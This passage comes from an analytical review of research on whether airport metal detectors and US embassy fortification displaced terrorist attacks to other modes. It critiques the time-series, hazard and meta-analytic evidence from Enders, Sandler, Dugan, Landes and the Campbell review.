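| Long run | −5 | +3 | −2 | 0.60 |

The long-run effects are the values at which y₁ and y₂ stop changing from one quarter to the next. For hijackings, y₁ = 0.4y₁ − 3, so y₁ = −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5. For other hostage events, y₂ = −0.2 × (−5) + 0.5y₂ + 0.5, so 0.5y₂ = 1.5 and y₂ = 3. In the long run, screening prevents five hijackings a quarter and adds three other hostage events, so the substitution rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

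An evaluation after one year would have been too optimistic. Over the first four quarters, screening prevents about 16.8 hijackings and adds 6.3 other events, or 0.38 for each hijacking prevented. The combined total is lowest in the second quarter, so an evaluation at six months would have shown the programme's best result. The total then rises again as the attackers adjust.

Of the long-run rise of 3 in other hostage events, 1 comes directly from the policy term. The other 2 come from the fall in hijackings, through the −0.2 coefficient that links other hostage events to earlier hijackings. If that coefficient were +0.2, the two modes would be complements. Other hostage events would still rise by 0.5 in the first quarter, but they would fall by 1 in the long run, and the substitution rate would be −0.2. First-quarter data alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

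Analysts also use VARs to test whether one series helps to predict another. Enders and colleagues did this for domestic and transnational incidents with casualties from late 1979 to 2007, leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan. They found that past domestic attacks helped to predict transnational ones, but found no significant effect in the other direction. After an unexpected rise of about 47 domestic incidents in a quarter, there were about two more transnational incidents a quarter, but only from around the fourth quarter onwards, so such shifts can take a year to appear. These results don't establish that domestic attacks caused the transnational ones, because the same grievance might lead to attacks at home first and abroad later.

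The number of coefficients in a VAR also grows quickly as kinds of attack are added. With six kinds of attack and four past quarters of each, every equation has 24 coefficients on past values, plus a constant and the policy dummies. With 84 quarters of data, that leaves about three observations per coefficient. This is another reason to keep the list of attacks short.

### How the estimate can go wrong

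**Other events at the same time.** A dummy variable for January 1973 measures everything that changed that month and stayed changed. For American hijackings, it also picks up some of the effect of the agreement with Cuba the next month. Enders and Sandler had the same difficulty with the end of the Soviet Union, which came close in time to the war over Kuwait. One way to detect the problem is to look at attacks that the policy could not plausibly have affected, directly or through substitution. If these change in the same quarter, something besides the policy changed too, perhaps only the people coding the data.

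More data don't always help separate the effects of two policies. The United States strengthened security at its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985, and adding later years to the data doesn't add any quarters between those dates. Effects can also overlap. If one influence grows gradually but the analyst models it as a single jump, the estimate for a later dummy variable will include some of that growth.

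A government that introduces screening at every airport on the same day leaves no unscreened airports at home for comparison. Studies of policing often have a comparison group. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 78 tests in which small, high-crime places received extra police attention and similar places received routine policing. A citywide fall in crime would appear in both groups.

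Using foreign airports as the comparison group can exaggerate the benefit of screening, because some of the hijackers may have moved there. Suppose screening reduces hijackings at home by 5 a quarter but increases them abroad by 2. An analyst who takes the difference between the two changes will report that screening prevented 7 hijackings, when the net reduction was only 3. Crime researchers avoid this problem by studying the areas around the targeted places separately from the comparison places. Braga and colleagues found that crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding areas than to move into them. This design is hard to copy for terrorism, because the next most attractive target may be on another continent.

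**Rare attacks.** Suppose that other hostage events average 20 a quarter and occur independently. The quarterly count would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of 20. With 20 quarters before the policy and 20 after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4, so a rise would have to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The true rise of 3 in the invented case would therefore be detected only a little over half the time. Real attacks come in campaigns, which increases the variation and makes a rise harder to detect. A finding of "no significant rise in other attacks" is therefore often to be expected whether or not there was substitution.

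An analyst who examines eight kinds of attack and four policies has 32 coefficients to test. If no policy had any effect and the tests are independent, there is still about an 81 per cent chance that at least one coefficient will look significant at the 5 per cent level. Choosing the dates after looking at the data raises that chance. Enders and Sandler acknowledge that they found two of their dates, for the rise of religious terrorism and the end of the Cold War, by searching for those that fitted best.

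Weak results of this kind tend to shrink when new data are added. When Enders and Sandler added 14 quarters to their series of fatal incidents, the estimated first-quarter effect of metal detectors fell from 5.62 to 4.71 and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. It was barely significant in a version without two of the other policies. The effect for the end of the Cold War fell from 6.77 to 2.50. They argue that the effect of detectors on hijackings would hold up after any such addition, because it was so large and lasted so long. This is probably right, and it points to a general weakness in estimates of the substitution rate, which depend on both the fall in targeted attacks and the rise in others, because the rise is usually much harder to establish.

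The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease objected that displaced offences may spread so thinly over types of crime and places that they can't be told apart from ordinary variation. Even a careful study can't fully answer this objection, and a wider one only leaves more room for offences to spread. Suppose the three extra attacks a quarter are spread over ten kinds of attack or ten countries, each with an average of 20. Each series rises by 0.3, too little to notice. Adding the ten together doesn't help, because the total rises by only 3 and would have to rise by nearly 9 to pass the test.

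An analyst can't prove that there was no displacement, but can still use the data to rule out large shifts. If the estimated rise in a single series is zero, with a margin of 2.8 either way, and hijackings fell by 5, the substitution rate into that series is probably below 0.56, so full replacement there is unlikely. With all ten series together, the margin is about 8.8 and the upper limit on the rate is about 1.75, which excludes very little. Analysts should report these limits, not only whether a result was significant. The wider margin is also a strong reason to test a short list of likely alternatives, since testing every kind of attack at once will seldom give a conclusive result.

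### Hazard and changepoint models

A hazard model uses the time between attacks instead of the number in each quarter. It estimates how likely the next attack is at any moment, given the time since the last one, and how much a policy raises or lowers that likelihood. Dugan and colleagues used one to study hijackings. Because the model uses exact dates, it can handle a policy that begins in the middle of a quarter, and it treats quiet periods as long intervals rather than a row of zeros. It can also include facts about the previous attack, such as whether it succeeded, which matters if hijackers imitate one another.

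To study substitution, the analyst would estimate a hazard for each kind of attack. Suppose screening multiplies the hazard of hijacking by 0.4 and that of kidnapping by 1.2. If there were 8 hijackings and 20 kidnappings per year before screening, and the hazards are otherwise constant, hijackings fall by 4.8 per year and kidnappings rise by 4. The substitution rate is 4/4.8, or 0.83, although a 20 per cent increase in kidnappings might look small beside a 60 per cent fall in hijackings. Hazard models don't solve the problem of other events that coincide with the policy, and their estimates are still imprecise when only a handful of attacks occur after it begins.

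Changepoint models estimate when a series changed without using the date of the policy, so they are a useful check on the analyst's expectations. If kidnappings began to rise in 1971, the metal detectors introduced in 1973 did not start the rise, even though a dummy for 1973 might well be significant. A changepoint in several series at the start of 1998 would suggest a change in the GTD rather than in terrorism.

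Enders and Sandler tried a related approach on their fatal incidents, a threshold model in which terrorism switches between a quiet state and a busy one. In their estimates, the number of incidents tends towards about 13 a quarter in the quiet state and 21.5 in the busy state, with the switch at 18. This model fitted better than the one with six policies and political events, although it included none of them. That should reduce confidence in the individual policy effects for this series. But they point out that a threshold model can't be used to estimate the effect of a particular policy.

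When the counts are noisy, the date estimated by a changepoint model may be off by several quarters. A changepoint near the start of a policy is therefore fairly weak evidence that the policy worked, while one well before the start is a good reason to look for another cause. It makes sense to run such a model alongside a VAR rather than in place of it.

### How few studies have looked

Very few evaluations have measured displacement. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) is an evidence map, which shows what researchers have studied and where the gaps are. It includes 70 eligible studies, 58 of them on policing. Twenty measured something related to terrorism, 14 of them the number of incidents, and only one measured displacement or diffusion. Many of the rest examined other outcomes, such as whether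 investigators could detect lies or whether agencies shared information.

The map understates the evidence on hijackings and embassies. It covers only the police, courts and corrections, in work published from 2002 to 2021, so it leaves out the early economic studies. Sydes and colleagues also required strong research designs and rejected 209 other studies of terrorism or radicalisation that lacked them. Some governments may have evaluations that they can't publish because the data are sensitive. Even so, only one of the map's 70 studies is about displacement, so anyone trying to judge a recent police programme has almost no evidence to use.

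In *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025) plan a map of research closer to this subject. It will cover measures such as barriers, bag searches, cameras and guards at places like schools, stations and restaurants. They knew of no earlier map or systematic review of such measures against terrorism. They plan to record every form of displacement, including a change of perpetrator. They will also include studies that compare attacks before and after a measure without a control group. This will bring in more evidence, but readers will have to check whether other events at the same time could explain each such study's results.

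## What airport metal detectors did to hijackings and other attacks

Researchers have tested whether passenger screening led terrorists to substitute other attacks more thoroughly than they have tested this for any other counterterrorism measure. They agree that hijackings fell after January 1973. The evidence that other attacks rose as a result is weaker, and most of it comes from a few authors who used the same records.

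### How many hijackings screening prevented

To estimate how many hijackings screening prevented, Landes forecast how many would have happened without it. He used quarterly counts for American aircraft to estimate how hijackings responded to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison after arrest and the length of the sentence. According to a systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), he also allowed for the number of flights, unemployment, population and consumer spending.

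Landes then used the pattern up to the end of 1972 to forecast hijackings over the next four years, assuming no compulsory screening and no change in a hijacker's chance of arrest from its 1972 level. Dugan and colleagues report that he forecast 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that took place. On those figures, screening and the higher risk of arrest prevented about four in five of the hijackings that would otherwise have occurred, or 2.6 to 4.2 every three months.

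That forecast is moderate. Landes counted 124 hijackings from 1968 to 1972, a pace that would have produced 99 over the next four years. His forecast implies a total of 52 to 78.

Hijackings came in waves, however, which makes any forecast doubtful. Dugan and colleagues summarise work by Holden, who studied American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and found that successful ones inspired others of the same type. Each successful hijacking for ransom led on average to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, and each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 more. Failed attempts did not inspire others. If Holden is right, a wave of ransom hijackings dies out once fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Few of the parajackers got away, so their wave may have been close to its end before the detectors arrived.

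Screening could also have reduced hijackings by limiting imitation. Each successful hijacking it prevented would have left one fewer example for others to copy, so hijackings could have fallen by more than the number of hijackers the detectors would have caught.

The FAA recorded a hijacking only if the hijacker had got past the security gate, so its figures left out anyone arrested at the detector with a gun. The recorded fall in attempts therefore combines people who were caught at the gate with people who never went to the airport. This also matters for substitution, because only the second group remained free to take up other attacks such as kidnapping.

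Landes's results on punishment are less clear than his results on screening. Dugan and colleagues say that longer sentences were associated with significantly fewer hijackings. Lum and colleagues used figures from a version of his model that also controlled for foreign hijackings, and found no significant effect of harsher punishment. They probably disagree because they used different versions of the model.

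### Counting the other attacks

Cauley and Im (1988), in *Intervention Policy Analysis of Skyjackings and Other Terrorist Incidents*, applied intervention analysis to hijackings, hostage-taking, the seizure of buildings and attacks on diplomats. Lum and colleagues describe the study's data as monthly counts from 1968 to 1979. Cauley and Im tested airport screening and two later measures, the extra security at embassies in 1976 and a UN convention on crimes against diplomats in 1977. Hijackings fell after screening began, while some other attacks rose, and they suggested that terrorists had substituted these attacks for hijackings.

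Sandler and colleagues extended the period to 1988 and switched to quarterly counts. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and increased other kinds of hostage-taking, as their theory predicted, while international agreements had no discernible effect. The agreements condemned hijacking without making it physically harder, which makes them a useful comparison. Lum and colleagues report that UN action against hijacking was associated with fewer hijackings only when metal detectors accompanied it. A general change in international attitudes is therefore less likely to have ended the wave of hijackings.

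In *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* (1990), the same three economists, Enders, Sandler and Cauley, applied intervention analysis to four American measures: the metal detectors of January 1973, embassy security, the Reagan administration's "get-tough" laws, and the air raid on Libya in April 1986.

These studies estimated each series separately. Enders and Sandler used a VAR in 1993 to estimate several attack modes together, with quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and six policies. After airports installed metal detectors, they found:

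| Fell | Rose |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | Barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside |
| Incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings |
| | Assassinations |

Both economists and criminologists would predict the rise in barricade missions and kidnappings, because these are also forms of hostage-taking. Assassination has much less in common with hijacking, so its rise supports the economists' idea of a common budget if the same groups carried out both. But Enders and Sandler did not track individual groups, so the assassins may have been different people with their own reasons.

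Attacks on diplomats fell, though substitution away from hijackings would have increased them. Enders and Sandler treat the fall as evidence that some attack modes are complements, but a change in terrorists' goals around 1973 could have caused it even if hijackings and attacks on diplomats were unrelated.

A more basic difficulty is that the study's estimate of the detectors' long-run effect mostly compares five years around 1970 (20 quarters) with the sixteen years that followed (64 quarters). The later period included the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, which Sandler himself calls a watershed in the rise of religious terrorism. The other policy variables and the past values in the model account for some of the changes between the two periods, but may not account for all of them.

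Enders and Sandler report in their later work that each mode of terrorist attack has its own regular cycle, which is longer for complicated operations such as hijackings. With only five years of data before screening, it's also hard to separate the effect of a policy from the end of a long cycle in hijackings or the start of one in kidnappings.

### The agreement with Cuba

The most obvious rival explanation for the fall in hijackings is the February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. The agreement removed the reason to hijack a plane for anyone who wanted to live in Cuba, whether or not they could get a gun on board.

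There is good evidence that Cuba's policy could reduce hijackings. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, more than two years before airports screened every passenger. Dugan and colleagues found that the hazard of a hijacking to Cuba then fell by about a third, and the typical chance that such a hijacking would succeed dropped from 86 per cent to 50 per cent.

To test the measures of early 1973, Dugan and colleagues used a Cox model, a hazard model that needs no assumption about how the hazard changes over time. A coefficient of −0.949, for instance, multiplies the hazard by e^(−0.949), or 0.39, which is a fall of 61 per cent. The authors included hijackings from 1947 to 1985 and ran the model separately for different kinds of hijacking. Their coefficients and standard errors imply the following changes:

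| Hijackings | Number in the model | Change in hazard after early February 1973 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| Flights from US airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| Flights from other countries | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | −84% to −11% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |
| By others | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |

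These figures don't show the separate effects of the agreement and the metal detectors, because Dugan and colleagues had to combine them in one variable. The same variable includes the FAA's order to station police at checkpoints, which also took effect in February. All three measures began within about a month, and too few hijackings took place in that month to tell their effects apart.

If the agreement had been the main cause, hijackings to Cuba should have fallen more than the rest. They fell by about as much as hijackings in general, and hijackings of flights from US airports, where all three measures applied, fell the most. Hijackings from other countries also fell by about half, and most of those had nothing to do with Cuba. The agreement probably contributed, but it can't explain most of the worldwide decline. This comparison is only suggestive because the confidence interval for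 Cuba is wide.

Separating the effect of the detectors from that of the police matters less in practice, because a government that installs detectors will usually also provide police to arrest people caught carrying guns.

Dugan and colleagues also tried several later start dates for the variable and found no significant effect with any of them, which supports early 1973 as the turning point. But another of their results is a reason not to read too much into the dates. The FAA's early 1972 order for tighter screening applied only to flights from US airports. Hijackings from those airports did not fall afterwards, while hijackings elsewhere fell by a significant 40 per cent. The order could hardly have reduced hijackings abroad but not at home, so some other change must have reduced foreign hijackings in 1972.

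The size of the fall also depends on the trend in the model. Apart from the effects of policy, the estimated hazard of a hijacking rises by about 8 per cent a year. The 61 per cent fall is measured against this rising trend, so the true effect was smaller if the wave of hijackings was going to subside anyway. Even so, hijackings from US airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973, and the drop came when security changed. The conclusion that screening and the accompanying police prevented many hijackings is about as secure as any in this field.

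### Whether terrorists were among those who stopped

Dugan and colleagues found that the measures had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. If few terrorists stopped hijacking, few could have switched to kidnapping.

Dugan and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that someone committed to a cause is less worried about prison. However, they go too far in concluding that the measures had no impact on terrorists. Their best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by 47 per cent, which narrowly misses the 5 per cent significance level on their one-tailed test. With 123 cases, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of three-quarters to a small rise. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could also easily be due to chance (z = 0.78), and Dugan and colleagues describe the support for their prediction as weak.

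Another weakness of the test for terrorist hijackings is that the model assumes the new security began everywhere in February 1973. Only five of these hijackings started in the United States. The rest began in countries that introduced metal detectors later, often on dates the authors could not establish. This kind of error usually makes a real effect look smaller. It is reasonable to conclude that screening reduced terrorist hijackings too, though probably by less than it reduced other hijackings.

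Hsu and Apel used the GTD to follow groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. This is a better test of substitution than a worldwide count, because a rise in kidnappings by groups that had never attacked aviation would not affect it. Hsu and Apel ran interrupted time series for attack modes, target types and weapons. Including weapons makes sense because metal detectors stop guns and knives more reliably than they stop explosives.

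The mixture of displacement and diffusion is hard to reconcile with either a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other attacks or the view that the attackers just gave up.

The design would make the breakup of terrorist groups look like diffusion. Groups active enough to attack aviation by 1972 were near their peak, and many terrorist groups don't last long, so their attacks of every kind would have fallen as they broke up. The GTD could produce the opposite error, because it has only three years of data before the detectors, and any improvement in recording after 1972 would look like displacement. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. The design also leaves out groups that formed after 1973 and took to kidnapping because hijacking was already difficult.

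### Why an average of the studies settles little

Lum and colleagues tried to combine all the evidence on counter-terrorism in a review for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of social policy. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 looked as if they might contain an evaluation. They obtained 80 that seemed to contain one, and 21 of these included at least a minimal attempt to connect a policy with an outcome.

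Ten studies used a moderately rigorous method, such as an interrupted time series or a comparison with and without the policy. The reviewers dropped three medical studies. Five of the remaining seven dealt with airport security. Landes wrote one, Cauley and Im wrote another, and Enders and Sandler wrote three, one of them with Cauley.

The pooled results for airport security are widely quoted:

| Outcome | Average effect per unit of time | 95% confidence interval |
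|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other events | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

Dividing 6.75 by 6.25 gives a substitution rate of 1.08, close to the one-for-one replacement that Bocchino attributes to Enders's research. Even if the figures are correct, they don't establish a rate of 1, because taking the opposite ends of the two intervals gives rates from about 0.4 to 3. The interval for hijackings is also not centred on −6.25, as it normally would be with this method, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

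Lum and colleagues repeatedly warn that the averages are "for illustrative purposes only". People who quote the figures often leave out this warning, but it matters for several reasons.

The pooled estimates come largely from the same events, because all the airport studies except Landes's used versions of the records that Edward Mickolus compiled, which became ITERATE. If the first few years of those records missed some kidnappings, every study that used them would show the same false rise in kidnappings, and agreement among four such studies would be little stronger evidence than one study alone.

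A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If an average combines *k* equally precise estimates and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the true standard error is larger than the usual calculation gives by a factor of

√(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If eight estimates with a correlation of 0.5 lie behind the figure of +6.75, the interval widens by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1, from 3.7–9.8 to 0.2–13.3. With a correlation of 0.8, it would include zero. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small when the estimates overlap so much in both authors and data.

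The outcomes overlap as well. Enders and Sandler's 2000 study counted incidents that caused deaths or injuries, while their 1993 study counted attacks by mode. A kidnapping that ended in a killing could therefore raise the number of kidnappings in the 1993 study and the number of fatal incidents in the 2000 study. The average counts these as separate evidence that other attacks increased. Lum and colleagues also included short-run and long-run estimates for the same policy, which can't be independent either.

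The studies also differ in their unit of time. Most used quarters, but Cauley and Im used months. A fall of 2 hijackings a month is the same as a fall of 6 a quarter, but it enters the average as 2.

The figure of −0.96 for all findings together is the easiest to misread, because it is an average of separate results, while the net change in terrorism would be a sum across kinds of attack. Suppose four studies each find 6 fewer hijackings a quarter, and one of them also finds 10 more attacks of other kinds. The average of the five results is −2.8, but the only study that measured both found 4 more attacks in total. The review's average also gives more weight to more precise estimates, so a kind of attack with a small and steady count can have more influence than a common one. The lack of a significant change in this figure therefore does not show that the total number of attacks stayed the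 same.

Lum and colleagues also tested whether the findings all estimated the same underlying effect, and rejected this even within each type of policy. This is not surprising, because the outcomes range from assassinations to injuries.

The finding that hijackings fell holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on the average. Landes found the fall in records compiled by the FAA, and so did Dugan and colleagues, using different methods. The rise in other attacks has no comparable support from a second source. Hsu and Apel's work comes closest, but their results are mixed. CrimeSolutions adds that none of the pooled studies covers the period since 1996, so their findings may not apply to current airport security.

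### How large a rise the records could support

One simple check is the total number of transnational attacks, for which Sandler reproduces annual US State Department figures. These show how much the answer depends on the years an analyst chooses, though they don't establish what caused any change.

| Period | Average incidents a year |
|---|---|
| 1968–72 | 290 |
| 1970–72 | 377 |
| 1973–75 | 374 |
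| 1973–77 | 399 |
| 1973–88 | 501 |

The average number of incidents a year barely changes between the three years before January 1973 and the three years after, which would fit other attacks fully replacing hijackings. With five years on each side, the annual average rises by 110. Across all the years in Enders and Sandler's study, it rises by 211, or about 53 a quarter. Metal detectors can't have caused an increase that large, because it is several times the number of hijackings they could have prevented. Most of it reflects the growth of transnational terrorism, which had already gone from 125 incidents in 1968 to 558 in 1972. A VAR handles this growth far better than a comparison of averages does, but its estimate of the trend before screening relies on the same few years of data.

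Total incidents in the first year after airports introduced metal detectors don't suggest that other attacks, such as kidnappings, immediately replaced hijackings. Incidents fell by 213, from 558 in 1972 to 345 in 1973. In Dugan and colleagues' data, hijackings peaked at 39 a year from US airports and 64 a year from the rest of the world, so ending hijacking entirely could explain at most 103 of that drop. Other attacks must have fallen by at least 110. The year 1972 may have been exceptional, and groups may have needed a year or two to learn other methods. The total rose again to 394 in 1974 and 457 in 1976.

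Terrorists also had a limited number of hijackings to replace with other attacks. Dugan and colleagues classified only 123 hijackings over nearly four decades as terrorist. If half of them took place between 1968 and 1972, which is a generous assumption, there were about 12 a year. Screening that cut these by 47 per cent would have prevented about 6 a year. The pooled estimate of other attacks is 6.75 a quarter, or 27 a year. To account for all of these, terrorists who gave up hijacking would have had to carry out between four and five other attacks for each hijacking they abandoned. Even if screening had stopped every terrorist hijacking, they would have had to carry out more than two for each.

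Such a rate is possible, because a kidnapping or a shooting may need fewer people and less preparation than a hijacking. Some terrorist hijackings may also be missing from the count, since Dugan and colleagues could not identify a terrorist, ransom or Cuban motive in almost half of all cases. Still, one set of records that covers only a short period before the policy is weak evidence for a rate of 2 to 5. More likely, screening caused part of the rise in hostage-taking, and the general growth of terrorism caused much of the rest. If each abandoned terrorist hijacking led to one other attack, there would have been perhaps 6 to 12 more attacks a year worldwide, too few to notice in a total that often changed by more than 50 from year to year.

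## What fortifying embassies did to attacks on diplomats and others

It is harder to protect diplomats by fortifying embassies than to protect airline passengers by screening them at airports. Every passenger has to pass through the gate, so a detector there protects everyone on the flight. An ambassador lives outside the embassy, drives to work and attends receptions in other buildings. The embassy's walls protect her for only part of the day, and an attacker can wait until she leaves. Studies of embassy security disagree more than studies of hijacking, partly for this reason and partly because the United States designed its embassy programmes against several kinds of attack.

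### The programmes of 1976 and the 1980s

The United States increased security at its embassies and other missions in 1976, when the usual danger was a small armed group. Militants seized embassies in Khartoum, Stockholm, Kuala Lumpur and The Hague during the 1970s, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2016). Guards and locked doors can stop such a group, or at least delay it until the police arrive.

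The Congressional Research Service's *Embassy Security* describes a later programme to protect embassies from mobs. The State Department sent experts to posts where the host government could not or would not protect the embassy. They assessed the needs of embassies with a known high, medium or low threat of mob violence and recommended improvements.

Neither programme offered much protection against truck bombs. Bombers struck the US embassy in Beirut in April 1983, the Marine barracks there in October, and the embassy annex in September 1984. An advisory panel under Admiral Bobby Inman then set physical standards for embassy buildings. According to RANE's *Counterterrorism Funding* (2009), the panel's 1985 report helped bring about one of the great booms in security spending. In August 1986, Congress passed a diplomatic security law that established the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic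 Security (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

The main defence against a truck bomb is distance. A standard rule in blast engineering is that the distance at which a bomb produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive. A building that can withstand 100 kilograms at 30 metres can therefore withstand 800 kilograms at 60 metres. But an embassy on a city street has no room to move back, which is why protection became so expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Security Languishes*, published in 1998, argued that some embassies in busy urban areas would need entirely new buildings elsewhere, while cheaper measures would be enough at other posts.

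The two kinds of protection cover different attacks:

| Attack | Guards and controlled entrances | Distance and blast-resistant walls |
|---|---|---|
| Gunmen seize the building | Often stop it | Help by keeping attackers from the doors |
| A mob storms the compound | Delay it, which helps if the host government sends police | Delay it |
| A truck bomb explodes outside | Little effect, unless guards can keep the truck away | Greatly reduce the damage |
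| Gunmen shoot or kidnap staff elsewhere | No effect | No effect |

Attackers who still want to hit the embassy can also use a bigger bomb. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes research on whether attacks on protected targets become deadlier. The economists were more concerned with the last row of the table.

### The evidence for a shift

In a 1990 article in *Defence Economics*, Enders and colleagues found that spending to fortify US embassies had its intended effect but put diplomats from other countries at "somewhat greater risk". In a 1993 study, Enders and Sandler found that fortification reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

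The shift from American diplomats to other countries' diplomats and the shift from seizing buildings to killing people probably involve different attackers. A group that wants its own government to release prisoners can put pressure on it by kidnapping almost any foreign diplomat, so it has good reason to choose the least protected. A group whose quarrel is with the United States gains little from attacking another country's diplomats, and is more likely to attack Americans away from the embassy, such as on their way home from work.

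The second pattern is the better-known explanation of the results. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that terrorists attacked US embassy staff outside the grounds once the embassies became harder to attack. A US National Science Foundation (NSF) summary of Sandler's work describes the victims as officials and military personnel outside protected compounds. Including military personnel makes the explanation less convincing, because embassy walls had never protected them.

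The 2002 murder of the American diplomat Laurence Foley in Amman fits the pattern, and RANE cites it as an attack outside the protection of embassy security. But analysts can't tell from quarterly counts of assassinations whether the killers had first considered attacking the embassy. Even before 1976, assassins seldom needed to enter an embassy, so most of their victims would have died outside the grounds anyway. To support substitution as the explanation, an analyst would have to show that killings of embassy staff rose more than killings of other Americans abroad.

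Killings of diplomats can also rise for reasons unrelated to American security measures. Armenian militants killed a series of Turkish diplomats in Europe and North America in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In a study with a policy variable for 1976, those murders would look like an increased risk to non-US diplomats after the United States fortified its embassies. An analyst could exclude them and check whether the result holds.

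*Accelerating Transformation*, the chapter on 1979 to 1985 in the State Department's own history, describes a shift in the opposite direction, from attacks on individual diplomats to attacks on diplomatic buildings, which terrorists saw as symbols of the United States. According to the chapter, this was partly because well-trained cadres backed by Iran, Syria and Libya had replaced the individuals and small groups of a decade earlier.

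Both accounts could be right, because guards could have reduced barricade missions at embassies while truck bombings increased. The increase might be substitution, if attackers turned to bombs because of the guards, or it might only reflect the arrival of attackers who had bombs and sponsors. In either case, an analyst who looked only at barricade missions and assassinations would miss the attacks that led to the second programme.

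The evidence on that second programme is also thin. The data in the 1993 study end in 1988, about three years after the Inman report and little more than two after the 1986 law. In that time the State Department could have added guards and barriers but could hardly have replaced many buildings. The study's long-run estimates were calculated from the model's coefficients, which doesn't require a long period of observation, so they provide little evidence about the embassies the department built later.

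### What the Campbell count adds

People who say that fortifying embassies achieved nothing usually cite the Campbell review of counter-terrorism evaluations. It found 28 results on fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats. Three showed a significant fall in attacks, six a significant rise and nineteen no discernible effect. The average change was −0.45 attacks per period (95 per cent confidence interval −2.17 to +1.27).

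Most of the count comes from the same economists whose findings it appears to contradict, so it is not independent evidence against them. The review's chart lists 19 estimates, along with long-run versions of some of them. Enders and Sandler produced 16 of the 19, ten in their 1993 study and six in their 2000 study of casualties. The review's count therefore already includes the 1993 finding of fewer barricade missions and more assassinations.

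The review also left out the *Defence Economics* article but included the three economists' other 1990 paper, which examined UN conventions and resolutions, metal detectors and the raid on Libya. That paper didn't study fortification, so its two estimates in the embassy category must measure the effect of something else, probably the UN convention on crimes against diplomats. An average of the effects of a treaty and of fortification has little meaning because the two measures are so different.

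Many of the nineteen results without a discernible effect are also unsurprising. They cover outcomes such as hijackings, threats and miscellaneous bombings, and embassies are not fortified to prevent hijackings. If fortification reduced one kind of attack, increased another and left several unchanged, the count of results would look much like this one. As with the airport results, the average effect could be close to zero even if the fall and the rise were both real.

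The reviewers counted nine significant results in 28 tests at the 5 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce about 1.4 if the tests were independent. This suggests that something changed when the United States introduced these measures, but the tests overlap, so the excess is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers also saw no clear pattern in which outcomes rose and which fell, which is a fair objection to the substitution account because that account predicts a pattern.

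The confidence interval also includes large effects. If the period is a quarter, as in most of these studies, the interval runs from almost nine fewer attacks a year to about five more. The reviewers were right that the results don't establish a benefit, but the results aren't evidence that there was none. In a later article the reviewers suggested that hardening may work better in controlled settings, and that an airport is easier to control than the street outside an embassy or a diplomat's route to work. This seems right to me, though it would explain a small benefit better than it would explain a rise in other attacks.

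### A later analysis that found no shift

A later chapter from Rutgers University on interrupted time-series methods uses the fortification of US embassies as its worked example. The analysis found fewer attacks on US diplomatic targets and no increase elsewhere. Attacks on other US interests also fell, a diffusion of benefits.

The chapter presents its analysis as preliminary and is mainly meant to teach the method. Its result still deserves attention because it is the opposite of what most people who cite the 1990 and 1993 studies would expect.

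Fortifying embassies could also protect other Americans if the same cells attacked both. A cell that came to a city to bomb the embassy might leave if it found the embassy too well guarded, which would make the local airline office safer too. However, attacks on other targets could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to embassy security.

One possible reason is that the 1986 law covered more than embassies. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-399* (1986) also has a title on security at military bases abroad and another on the criminal punishment of international terrorism, with jurisdiction over acts committed outside the United States. If a study dates embassy fortification from this law, its policy variable also measures any effect of better-protected bases and more prosecutions. It may also measure effects of the American raid on Libya, which took place four months earlier.

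Declining state sponsorship could also explain a drop in embassy attacks. According to the University of Alabama article, Enders and Sandler attributed a decline in transnational terrorism partly to reduced state sponsorship and waning interest in Marxism. If the embassy bombers of the early 1980s depended on sponsors, as the State Department's history suggests, losing those sponsors would have reduced attacks on embassies and on other American targets at the same time. A researcher using a time series that extends past the end of the Cold War could easily attribute this reduction to fortification.

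### Why the studies disagree, and what would decide between them

Part of the disagreement may come from the way the studies group attacks. Enders and Sandler sorted attacks by method, while the Rutgers chapter sorted them by target. Suppose fortification had these effects on the number of attacks per year:

| Attack | Change |
|---|---|
| Seizures of US embassies | −4 |
| Bombings of US embassies | −2 |
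| Assassinations of US embassy staff elsewhere | +3 |
| Attacks on other US interests | −1 |
| Assassinations of non-US diplomats | +1 |

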